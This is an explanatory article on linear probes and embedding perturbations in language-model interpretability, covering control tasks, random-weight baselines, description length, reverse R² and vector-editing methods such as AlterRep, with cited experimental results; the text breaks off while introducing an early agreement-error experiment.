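# Linear probes and embedding perturbations: testing whether a language model can generalise from what it encodes

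## What are probes and embedding perturbations, and what are they meant to find out?

Linear probes and embedding perturbations are two methods for studying the inner workings of a language model, the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT. A language model turns each word it receives into a list of numbers and computes with these lists. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover some property of a word, such as its part of speech or its first letter, from the numbers. An embedding perturbation is a deliberate change to the numbers, which researchers make to see how the model's behaviour changes. Probing shows what information the numbers hold, and perturbing them tests whether the model relies on that information. Researchers often also want to know whether the model will behave correctly with words and cases that its training did not cover, but neither method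 can settle this on its own.

### How a token becomes a prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer, the standard design for these models, processes a token. The model has an embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector (an ordered list) of d numbers, called the token embedding. The first step only looks up the token's row, so a token has the same embedding in every sentence.

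The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a feed-forward block does further computation on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state is the vector that the model holds for a position after a given layer. Unlike the embedding, it depends on the surrounding text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The vector for "Orleans" includes information from "New", and the vector for "in" includes information from all the words before it. The model predicts the next token only from the last hidden state of the last token, so that vector must already contain anything relevant from the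 earlier words.

To make the prediction, the model compares this final hidden state h with a second table, the unembedding matrix, which holds an output vector u for each token. The product uₖ·h is the score of token k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(uₖ·h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·h)

A good model will give "Louisiana" a high probability here and "banana" a low one.

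Each token therefore has one vector for when the model reads it and another for when the model predicts it. In a model with tied weights, these are the same vector. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended tying after it made several recurrent networks, an older design, smaller and improved their predictions. Practice now varies, mostly with model size. The Qwen3 models tie their weights up to 4 billion parameters and untie them from 8 billion (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*), while OLMo 2 and 3 untie them at every size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that still tie their weights.

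Tying the input and output embeddings affects what a probe of them can show. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After a linear alignment, the tied vectors had a mean cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.719 with the untied output vectors, against 0.525 with the untied input vectors. So a property that a probe finds in a tied embedding may be there because it helps the model predict the token, and the later layers may make little use of it when the token is an input.

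Whether a model ties its input and output vectors also affects what happens to a novel token, one that never appeared in training. Press and Wolf derived the training updates for their recurrent networks. In an untied model, each step changes every output vector but only one input vector, that of the word the model has just read. Rare words therefore get few updates to their input vectors, and a word that never occurs gets none from the prediction error. In a tied model, the missing word's vector does change, but only through its use as an output vector, and those updates always push towards making the word less probable.

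### The probe and the perturbation

For a property with two values, a linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is an embedding or hidden state from the model, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·x means that the probe multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A positive score stands for one label and a negative score for the other. With more than two labels there is one set of weights for each, which makes w a matrix W. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the form softmax(Wh + b) on image classifiers and gave such classifiers the name "probes". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) still defines a linear probe by the same expression, Wh + b.

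Researchers first run the model on many inputs and save the vectors, each with its correct label. They then adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels, and measure accuracy on examples they didn't use for fitting. The model stays frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they take readings without changing it. The score rises fastest when a vector moves in the direction of the fitted weight vector w, which is called the probe direction.

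Alain and Bengio explain the use of such a simple classifier by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of the image file. The code contains at least as much information, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from the photograph. Similarly, the layers of a network cannot add information about the input, but they can rearrange it so that a simple classifier can find it. A linear probe measures how far they have done so. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the vectors better than suitable baselines can. The baselines matter because a probe can score well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

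A perturbation replaces the vector x with a changed vector x′ while the rest of the model stays fixed. The change may remove information, swap in information from another input or push the vector in a chosen direction. Researchers then compare the two outputs. They also need to predict how the output should change, since random damage changes outputs too. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model will probably rank "are" above "is" after the word "People". If an experimenter edits the vector for "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more probable. A model counts as using information when changing that information alters the output in the way its meaning implies.

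### Decodable, used, and enough for new cases

A high probe score is evidence that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov attributes this limitation to the procedure, which trains the model and the probe in separate steps and doesn't involve the model's own task in the probing step.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show the gap between what probes can decode and what the model uses in very small models. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read from the hidden states how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two of them were in the nesting. Removing the depth information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions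 of the task. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its partner cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link. However, interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the depth and distance directions play some part in determining where the model attends. A finding that information is not used therefore applies only to the place in the model and the kind of change that were tested.

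Vectors can also influence a model's output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for the parts of the image containing objects influenced the answer, although probes could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, probes could easily recover the count from the vectors for those same parts, but these vectors no longer influenced the output.

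Even information that a model uses may not help it with cases it hasn't learned. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses the possibility that a model works like a look-up table. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 gives correct answers but doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. Testing whether a model is like this requires cases that were missing from its training. Yetman cites a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its makers retrained it with a quarter of the possible games left out, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when they tested it on the full range. This behavioural test, which used no probe, is good evidence of generalisation.

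The word "generalisation" causes trouble here, because the literature applies it to three different things.

- A probe generalises if it is accurate on vectors that were not in its own training data. Herrmann and Levinstein report that probes for telling true statements from false ones fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The fall is a fact about the probes. It leaves open how well the model itself handles negation.
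- A model generalises if it behaves correctly on cases that its training did not cover. The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues kept an accuracy of at least 99.4% on strings outside the training range of length and depth. The depth and distance probes did badly on the same strings. They kept the rough order of the values, but their errors were larger than those of someone who always guessed the average.
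- The effect of a perturbation generalises if it persists from one input to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests the practice of adding one fixed vector to a model's hidden states to encourage a behaviour. The average effect was in the intended direction for every type of prompt, yet 29% to 43% of the samples moved in the opposite direction.

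A probe's accuracy on held-out data and the persistence of a perturbation's effect are at most indirect evidence about whether a model can generalise from what it encodes, because that is a question about the model's own behaviour.

### A toy example

Suppose a model's embeddings have only two numbers each. Every known word with label A has the embedding (1, 1), and every known word with label B has (−1, −1). The model's output depends only on the second number. The model answers A if that number is positive, B if it is negative, and gives no answer if it is zero. A researcher trains a probe and obtains the weights (0.5, 0.5), with b = 0.

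| Embedding | Probe score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), known word with label A | 1 | A |
| (−1, −1), known word with label B | −1 | B |
| (−1, 1), the A word with its first number flipped | 0 | A |
| (1, −1), the A word with its second number flipped | 0 | B |
| (0, 0), a new word | 0 | none |

The probe is right about every known word, including any that the researcher held out. It weights the two numbers equally, but flipping the first doesn't change the model's answer, while flipping the second reverses it. In the last three rows, the probe gives the same score, 0, but the model does three different things.

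The model has no answer for the new word, however well it stores the known ones. Its rule for reading the second number still works, but the new word's second number is zero. Flipping the sign of that number therefore reverses the answer for every known word and changes nothing for the new one. An experimenter who perturbed only known words would see the answer reverse every time and could wrongly expect the model to handle new words too.

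### Harding's criteria

Researchers often go beyond calling a property "decodable" or "used" and write that part of a model "represents" it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for this claim, information, use and misrepresentation, and describes an experiment for each. In her imaginary running example, the language model BERT has to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." Someone suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding uses the example to ask what would have to be true of the model for that explanation to be correct.

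The information criterion requires the vectors to carry information about the property, here the part of speech. The test is whether an ordinary probe has a low average error on inputs it has not seen. A low error guarantees at least a certain amount of mutual information, which measures how much the vectors reduce uncertainty about the label.

To test whether a model uses a property, the experimenter changes the vector so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give almost the same predictions as before. If the model then does its task worse, it was using the information. Keeping the other predictions stable guards against false positives. For example, given "The man with the children [blank] at us", BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". An edit meant to remove information about number (singular or plural) might also scramble information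 about which words depend on which. The preference for "waves" would then disappear for a reason that has little to do with number.

Misrepresentation requires that the vector could, at least in principle, encode the property incorrectly. To test this, the experimenter moves the vector until the probes give the true label, again leaving other properties undisturbed, and checks whether the model's output improves. If BERT classified the sentence as ungrammatical because the vector encoded "waltzes" as a verb, then moving the vector towards "noun" should make BERT rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

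No experiment can fully meet these conditions, since nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding accepts this and treats representation as a matter of degree. Yetman raises two other objections. The first is that misrepresentation need not explain failure, since a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still serves a highway driver well. The second is that Harding ties her criteria to a particular task, which she defines as a fixed set of inputs. A map ought to explain journeys between any two points in the city, so Yetman asks that a representation support behaviour that stays reliable when conditions vary.

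The objection about tasks is more serious for anyone interested in new words. In the toy example, the second number meets all three of Harding's criteria if the task consists only of known words, because a known word with the wrong second number would get the wrong answer, and correcting the number would correct the answer. The word at (0, 0) is outside that task, so only a test that includes such words would reveal the failure.

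## What does a high or low probe score show?

Harding's information criterion depends on a probe having a low error on inputs it has not seen. A probe can achieve this for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. It may have memorised the labels of individual words, or the test data may leak the answer. The vectors may also contain so much information that a probe could extract almost anything from them. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a comparison, and researchers have proposed several.

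### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech might detect something that the vectors of all nouns share. It might instead detect that a vector represents "dog" and apply the label "noun", which it memorised for that word during training. Either method gives the right answer when "dog" appears in a new sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get by recall alone. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. The language model cannot have learned these tags. A probe can predict them only by working out which word it has been given and remembering that word's tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

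selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes scored almost the same on the real tags. But the probe with a hidden layer also learned nearly all of the arbitrary ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Using a much smaller hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. The linear probe was more selective still, though its control score of 71.2% shows that linear probes can also memorise a good deal.

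Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain why the probe was slightly more accurate there.

For the same kind of probe, subtracting selectivity from accuracy in these figures gives a control score of 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, which makes it harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

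*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solver would simply memorise each word's tag. The paper proposes keeping the real labels, applying a "control function" to the vectors, and measuring how much information about the labels is lost. Belinkov cites later work which found the control-task and control-function criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in practice. He adds that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences.

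Researchers can also compare the real labels with coherent alternatives. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) studied a language model trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. They trained probes to recover the robot's intermediate positions, which never appeared in the model's training text. They made the comparison labels by running the same commands under different rules. If those labels are at least as easy to probe, under conditions that Jin and Rinard define, a higher score for the true rules must come partly from what the model learned. The method needs a known set of rules, so it is hard to apply to natural language. Jin and Rinard point out, for example, that nobody can say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

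### Shuffling labels per word and per item

Many researchers use a simpler control that tests something different, in which they shuffle the labels among individual examples. Suppose there are 100 words, half with label A and half with label B, and each word occurs in ten sentences. Eight of each word's sentences go into the probe's training data and two into the test data. One imaginary probe only identifies the word and outputs the label most often paired with it in training. Another cannot identify words and only uses a real A-or-B signal in the vectors.

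| Labels | Probe that recalls words | Probe that reads the property |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled per word | 100% | about 50% |
| Shuffled per item | about 50% | about 50% |

When the experimenter shuffles labels per word, the label for "dog" may change from A to B, but it changes for all ten "dog" examples. A probe can still learn the new label from the eight training examples and apply it to the two test examples. When the experimenter shuffles per item, each "dog" example gets its own random label, so the training examples don't help predict the test labels. Both probes then fall to chance, however they solved the real task. A per-item shuffle can therefore reveal mistakes in the procedure, such as testing on the training data, but it cannot show whether a probe relied on recall.

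*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used shuffled class labels to check a probe that sorts a model's retrieved evidence into three classes. Average accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and fell to 0.332, which is chance, with the shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probe depends on meaningful labels, but a probe that relied on something superficial, such as text length, would also have fallen to chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) guards against this by adding a classifier that uses only short character sequences from the text, not the model's vectors.

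Shuffling labels is a more informative test if the shuffle preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which would not lower the accuracy of a probe that used only position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so they had used something besides position. Similarly, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shuffles category labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and vector size.

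### Splitting the data by word

A more direct remedy for recall is to put all examples of each word in either the training data or the test data. In the example above, the probe that recalls words would then score 50% on the real labels, because every test word would be new to it, while the probe that reads the property would still score 100%.

The split also determines what a control task can measure. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible control score is the share of test examples whose words occurred in training, plus chance on the others. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the classification tasks use the same words in training and test, so a control probe can score high by memorising. The tasks on short word sequences have no sequence in common between the two sets, so memorising sequences does not help the probe.

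Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked 17 standard probing datasets for repeats. In one part-of-speech dataset, OntoNotes, recall of the training data could solve 98.06% of the test items. After they removed those items, a linear probe on BERT scored 81.62%, and the same probe on a BERT with random weights scored 17.43%. The first probe had lost about 15% of its accuracy and the second about 72%. Much of the second probe's original accuracy evidently came from recall.

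Holding out words doesn't prevent other leaks. For example, some probes are meant to distinguish prompts that test the model from prompts in ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary prompts in the format of benchmark questions, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. This error rate fell to 7.2% after the researchers retrained the probe on data in which format and purpose varied independently.

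A probe may also score well by using information about neighbouring words, even when it receives only one vector at a time, which researchers often assume prevents this. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes to name the next word from a single BERT vector, and accuracy reached 62.3% with the best layer. A probe for grammar could therefore be learning to work out grammar from the information a vector holds about the surrounding words.

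Control tasks can't rule out that a probe is assembling the property from neighbouring words, because each random tag depends only on the word itself and the neighbours don't help predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the vectors genuinely encode the property. That goes too far if the probe might be assembling the property from neighbouring words, because the property would then be decodable even if the model had never computed it.

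### Networks with random weights

To test whether training put a property into the vectors, researchers run the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. The two scores can differ very little. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network, a linear probe for part of speech still scored 96.3%, close to the scores for ELMo's own layers.

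Random weights scramble the input but leave much of its information intact, so a property that is easy to tell from the input will probably survive. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found an extreme case in a network that designs molecules. For every chemical property tested, the probe's score on an untrained copy was at most 0.036 lower than its score on the trained network. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. The authors did not treat the high scores as evidence that the network had acquired chemical knowledge.

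The baseline can also support a probing result. *Inside the Loop* (2026) probed transformers trained to follow a chain of links from one node to the next. The probes had to read off nodes that the model reaches only after one or more steps. Their scores on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance, so the signal in the trained models came from training.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examines a task that tests whether models can report on their own internal states. The experimenter adds a vector to the hidden states of one sentence in a numbered list of nine, and the model has to say which sentence it was. A probe predicts the same thing from a hidden state after the list, where chance accuracy is 11.1%. In three networks with random weights, the probe reached 31.5% for the strongest added vectors and 11.5% when nothing had been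 added. A trace of the change evidently spreads to later positions even in untrained networks.

Rubin and colleagues then froze probes trained on these random networks and tested them on new text. The probes scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new numbered sentences, but only 11.1% to 12.2% on the same sentences without numbering. So a probe can pass a test on unseen sentences and still depend on the text's layout. The test doesn't isolate the effect of numbering, since removing it also shortens the text and shifts every position. The lower scores also don't show that the information was gone, because a new probe trained on unnumbered text might have found it.

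### Description length

Accuracy takes no account of how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating the probe as a way of compressing labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives each correct label the probability p, the labels cost

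label bits = −Σ log₂ p(correct label)

With 1,000 examples and two labels, Alice needs 1,000 bits to send Bob the labels if she has no probe. If a probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, she needs about 152. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also account for it. There are two ways to do this.

- The variational code adds the cost of describing the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α of likely weights, and training produces a distribution β of weights that fit the labels. The extra cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(β‖α), which measures how far β has moved from α. A weight that Alice can leave vague costs little.
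- The online code never sends any weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to encode the next portion, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the labels. The total is short if the probe learns quickly from few examples.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the same ELMo tasks as Hewitt and Liang, using a probe with two hidden layers. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random control tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative. A word's embedding identifies the word but is the same everywhere it appears, so it can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Under the variational code, however, the real tags took 163 kilobits and the control tags took 267. In the first layer above the embeddings,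 the real tags took 85 kilobits and the control tags took 470.

Code length was also less sensitive to the design of the probe. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one for eight of ten designs, while the ranking by code length was correct for all ten.

Code length separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, the probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the embeddings, with code lengths of 209 and 273 kilobits. But the embeddings alone needed 483 kilobits, so even random mixing of the context made the tags much easier to learn.

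Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that such probes are necessary when the dataset is large, since a plain linear probe already separated BERT from its random version on most tasks once they had removed the repeats. They also argue that for simple probes the description length of the model depends only on the number of weights and examples, so only the description length of the labels depends on the vectors being probed.

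### Forward and reverse R²

Vectors with many numbers raise a further problem that better test data cannot remove. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) applies a classical result about random features. Each unit in a random network computes an arbitrary curved function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such units can approximate almost any smooth property of the input as closely as desired. A linear probe computes such a sum, so if the network is wide enough, the probe can score highly even if the network has learned nothing.

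For a property that takes numerical values, the usual score is R², the share of the property's variation that the probe predicts from the vectors. Kutluozen and colleagues use "forward" for this measure and add a reverse one, which predicts the vectors from the property:

reverse R² = 1 − (variation in the vectors that the property fails to predict) / (total variation in the vectors)

Suppose a vector has 100 unrelated numbers that all vary equally, and one of them is the property. Forward R² is 1 because a probe can read the property perfectly, but reverse R² is only 0.01 because the property explains a hundredth of the variation in the vectors.

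In their simulation, a fixed random transformation turns the two coordinates of a point in a square into 256 numbers, which a small network takes as input. With random weights, forward R² was close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide, but reverse R² settled near 0.2. When they trained networks 1,024 units wide to report the coordinates, forward R² was 1.000 with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reverse R² was 0.9935 with the penalty and 0.7841 without it. The probe score therefore did not show that the coordinates accounted for more of the network's variation with the penalty.

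All their tests on real models use vision models. A probe on the image model DINOv3 recovered the positions of people and animals in drawings with a forward R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for a random version of the network. On two standard sets of images, however, the trained model had the better forward score but the worse reverse score.

A feature can be perfectly encoded and still have a low reverse R². The first letter of a token, for instance, is one of a great many properties that embeddings encode, so it may explain little of the variation between them. Kutluozen and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing reverse R² with the highest value possible given the spread of the vectors.

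### Why a low score does not show absence

A linear probe can miss information even when it is encoded very simply, although Belinkov quotes early studies that took a low score to mean that the information was missing, or at least not there in a useful form. For example, suppose the label is A when two numbers in a vector have the same sign and B when their signs differ. The A vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the B vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right. But the product of the two numbers is positive for A and negative for B, and the later layers of a model can compute functions of that kind.

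A model may also pack more properties into its vectors than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that this can make a linear probe fail even if each property has its own direction. A probe also reads only one place in the model. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a negative result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point.

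A stronger probe may find information that a linear one misses, but the researcher then has to check again how much of the score comes from the probe itself. In one of Ray Choudhury and Kalra's tasks, the probe had to decide whether two words in a sentence were grammatically linked. After they removed the repeats, a linear probe on BERT scored 64.45%, and one with a hidden layer scored 86.72%. The probe with a hidden layer still scored 80.05% on a BERT with random weights. The linear probe had clearly missed something, but the stronger probe could achieve most of the improvement without a trained model.

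Stronger probes can also fail by memorising. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 probes with hidden layers. Of the 591 that fitted their training data well, 426 scored below 0.10 on held-out data. The paper acknowledges that a larger decoder might still find structure where its probes found none.

### Probing as a first filter

Probing is usually defended as a way to generate hypotheses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest which parts of a model might be causally linked to a concept, and testing those hypotheses by other means. Probes suit this purpose because they need little compute. A researcher can save the vectors once and train a probe for every layer, while perturbations require running the model again for each change.

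*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) suggests probing all layers and intervening first where the probe is informative. It reports results for two models that handle both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, changing a single direction at the probed layer had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points on spatial tasks. The probe was also informative in BAGEL, but neither changing a single direction nor changing a larger set had a selective effect.

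Filtering by probe score can also discard layers that matter. A researcher who intervened only where probes did well would have missed the influential middle layers of the image models that count objects. Probe scores are safer for deciding where to look first than for ruling layers out.

Belinkov also defends using probes for comparisons, such as whether a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but he thinks absolute claims about a model's vectors are hard to support. Comparisons need controls as well, since ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on accuracy but lower on selectivity.

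## What does changing an embedding add to a probe?

A probe can show that a property is decodable from an embedding. Researchers can then test whether the model uses that property by changing the embedding and comparing the model's output with a prediction made in advance.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) applied this logic to sentences such as "The skater the officers love [blank] happy." The missing verb should be "is", because it belongs to "skater", but "officers" is closer. To choose "is" by following the grammar, a model has to identify the blank as outside the clause "the officers love". The study trained probes on BERT to tell words inside such clauses from words outside them, then changed the blank's vector so that the probes classified it as inside the clause. If BERT uses this information,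 the change should make it more likely to predict "are". The change should not affect its choice when both nouns are singular or when the sentence has no such clause.

In layer 7 of 12, the change raised the probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points and had no significant effect on the sentences it should have left the same. The reverse edit, which marked the gap more firmly as outside the clause, lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but BERT had little room to improve because the probability was only 8% to begin with. On sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the reverse edit lowered the probability of that verb by up to 16 points. Probes could detect the clause boundary accurately at every layer, but only changes in layers 5 to 8 had the predicted effect.

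### Ways to change a vector

Let x be the vector and u the probe direction scaled to length 1. The product x·u measures how far x extends in that direction, and (x·u)u is the part of x that lies along it. Researchers change x in seven main ways.

- Erasure subtracts that part, which gives x − (x·u)u. If the model then does worse than it does under suitable controls, it was relying on something in that part of the vector.
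- Pushing subtracts more than the whole part, which gives x − k(x·u)u with k greater than 1. The vector now points the opposite way along u, so the model should behave as if the property had the opposite value. This is a more specific prediction than a drop in performance.
- Adding a direction gives x + cu, where c is the same for every vector. It tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, but the model may normally produce that behaviour by other means.
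- Interchange replaces the part along u with the same part of another input's vector y, which gives x − (x·u)u + (y·u)u. The new value came from a real input, so it has a realistic size, and the output should match what that value means.
- Replacing the whole embedding with another token's tests whether the model takes anything from that position. It can't show which property mattered, because everything about the token changes at once.
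- Replacing the embedding with a random vector shows how well the model can do from the rest of the prompt. If the model fails, the cause may be the missing information or the strangeness of the new vector.
- Adding noise changes every number by a small random amount. It measures how sensitive the model is in general and provides a baseline for more targeted changes.

In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, MW and JB use the pushing formula to study spelling. If x = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then x·u = 3.

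| k | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no change | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 1, erasure | (0, 4) | 4 |
| 2, reflection | (−3, 4) | 5 |
| 5, a stronger push | (−12, 4) | about 12.6 |

The second number, which stands for everything else in the vector, stays at 4, but it falls from 80% of the vector's length at the start to about 32% at k = 5. Transformers usually rescale vectors to a standard size before each block, so a strong push can weaken the other properties even though the formula doesn't change them.

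The effect of the formula also depends on where a vector starts. If x is (−3, 4), setting k = 2 gives (3, 4), which moves the vector towards the property instead of away from it. AlterRep, the method Ravfogel and colleagues used, avoids this by giving the part along u a chosen sign and then multiplying its size by a constant α. With a negative sign and α = 4, both (3, 4) and (−3, 4) become (−12, 4). For (3, 4), this is the same as setting k = 5 in the formula. In the BERT experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues applied AlterRep along eight probe directions at once.

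### Random directions, doses and a second property

Almost any large change will damage a model's output, so the researcher needs to know how much of the effect is specific to the probe direction. The usual control is a change of equal size in a random direction. The push from (3, 4) to (−12, 4) moves the vector by 15, so the random change should also move it by 15. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten sets of random directions, BERT's errors changed very little and did not follow the predicted pattern.

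For erasure, researchers often remove the same number of random directions instead. This is a looser match because a random direction in a d-dimensional space accounts on average for only 1/d of a vector's squared length, while a probe direction may account for much more. Erasing a probe direction can therefore change the vector more than erasing a random one.

Researchers should also test a range of perturbation sizes. An effect that appears with a small perturbation and grows steadily as the size increases is better evidence than one that appears only when the model fails at everything. In GPT-J, for example, MW and JB found that large perturbations made the model's definitions of words vague and generic, even when the direction was random.

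The third control is to check that a second property survives the change. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) do this in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* with "validation probes", trained separately from the probes that guide the change. They compute three scores between 0 and 1.

- Completeness measures whether the target property changed as intended. If the property has two values and the aim is to switch them, completeness is the average probability that the validation probe gives to the new value.
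- Selectivity measures how little the probe's predictions for other properties changed. This is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares real labels with random ones.
- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), where C is completeness and S is selectivity. Doing nothing to a vector is perfectly selective but achieves almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to 0.

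Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, trying to change the encoded grammatical number of a sentence's subject while preserving that of a nearby noun. Stronger changes were generally more complete and less selective. In the last layer, AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. Erasure with the same kind of probes scored 0.33, 0.78 and 0.46 on the same measures. They suggest that erasure does badly because no English sentence corresponds to its result. Changing the number of "boy" gives "boys", but the noun has no form without a number.

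These scores measure only what probes can read from the changed vector. A researcher still has to run the model to find out whether its behaviour changed.

### Input embeddings and later hidden states

A token's input embedding is the same in every sentence, so changing it tests what the model gets from the token itself. The change passes through every layer and can affect every later position. However, the model may still recover the property from the surrounding words. If an experimenter removes plural information from the embedding of "dogs" in "these dogs", the word "these" still shows that the noun is plural. In a model with tied weights, changing the token's row in the shared table would also change its score as a possible next token, so the experimenter should change the vector only at the position where the model reads the token.

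A later hidden state already includes context, so changing it can test properties that no single token has, such as whether a gap lies inside a clause. But attention may already have copied the information to other positions. Suppose that in layer 5 a model copies the information that "People" is plural to the next position. Editing the vector for "People" after layer 6 may then have no effect, even though the model does use that information. After the last layer, the only step left is to compare the vector with the output vectors. A change there tests only whether the property matters for that step, so it may have no effect even if the model used the property earlier.

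### Correcting agreement errors

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment that combined linear probes with embedding perturbations. It tested whether a recurrent language model gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one when several words separated the subject from the verb. The test used 41 original sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, made by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical type.

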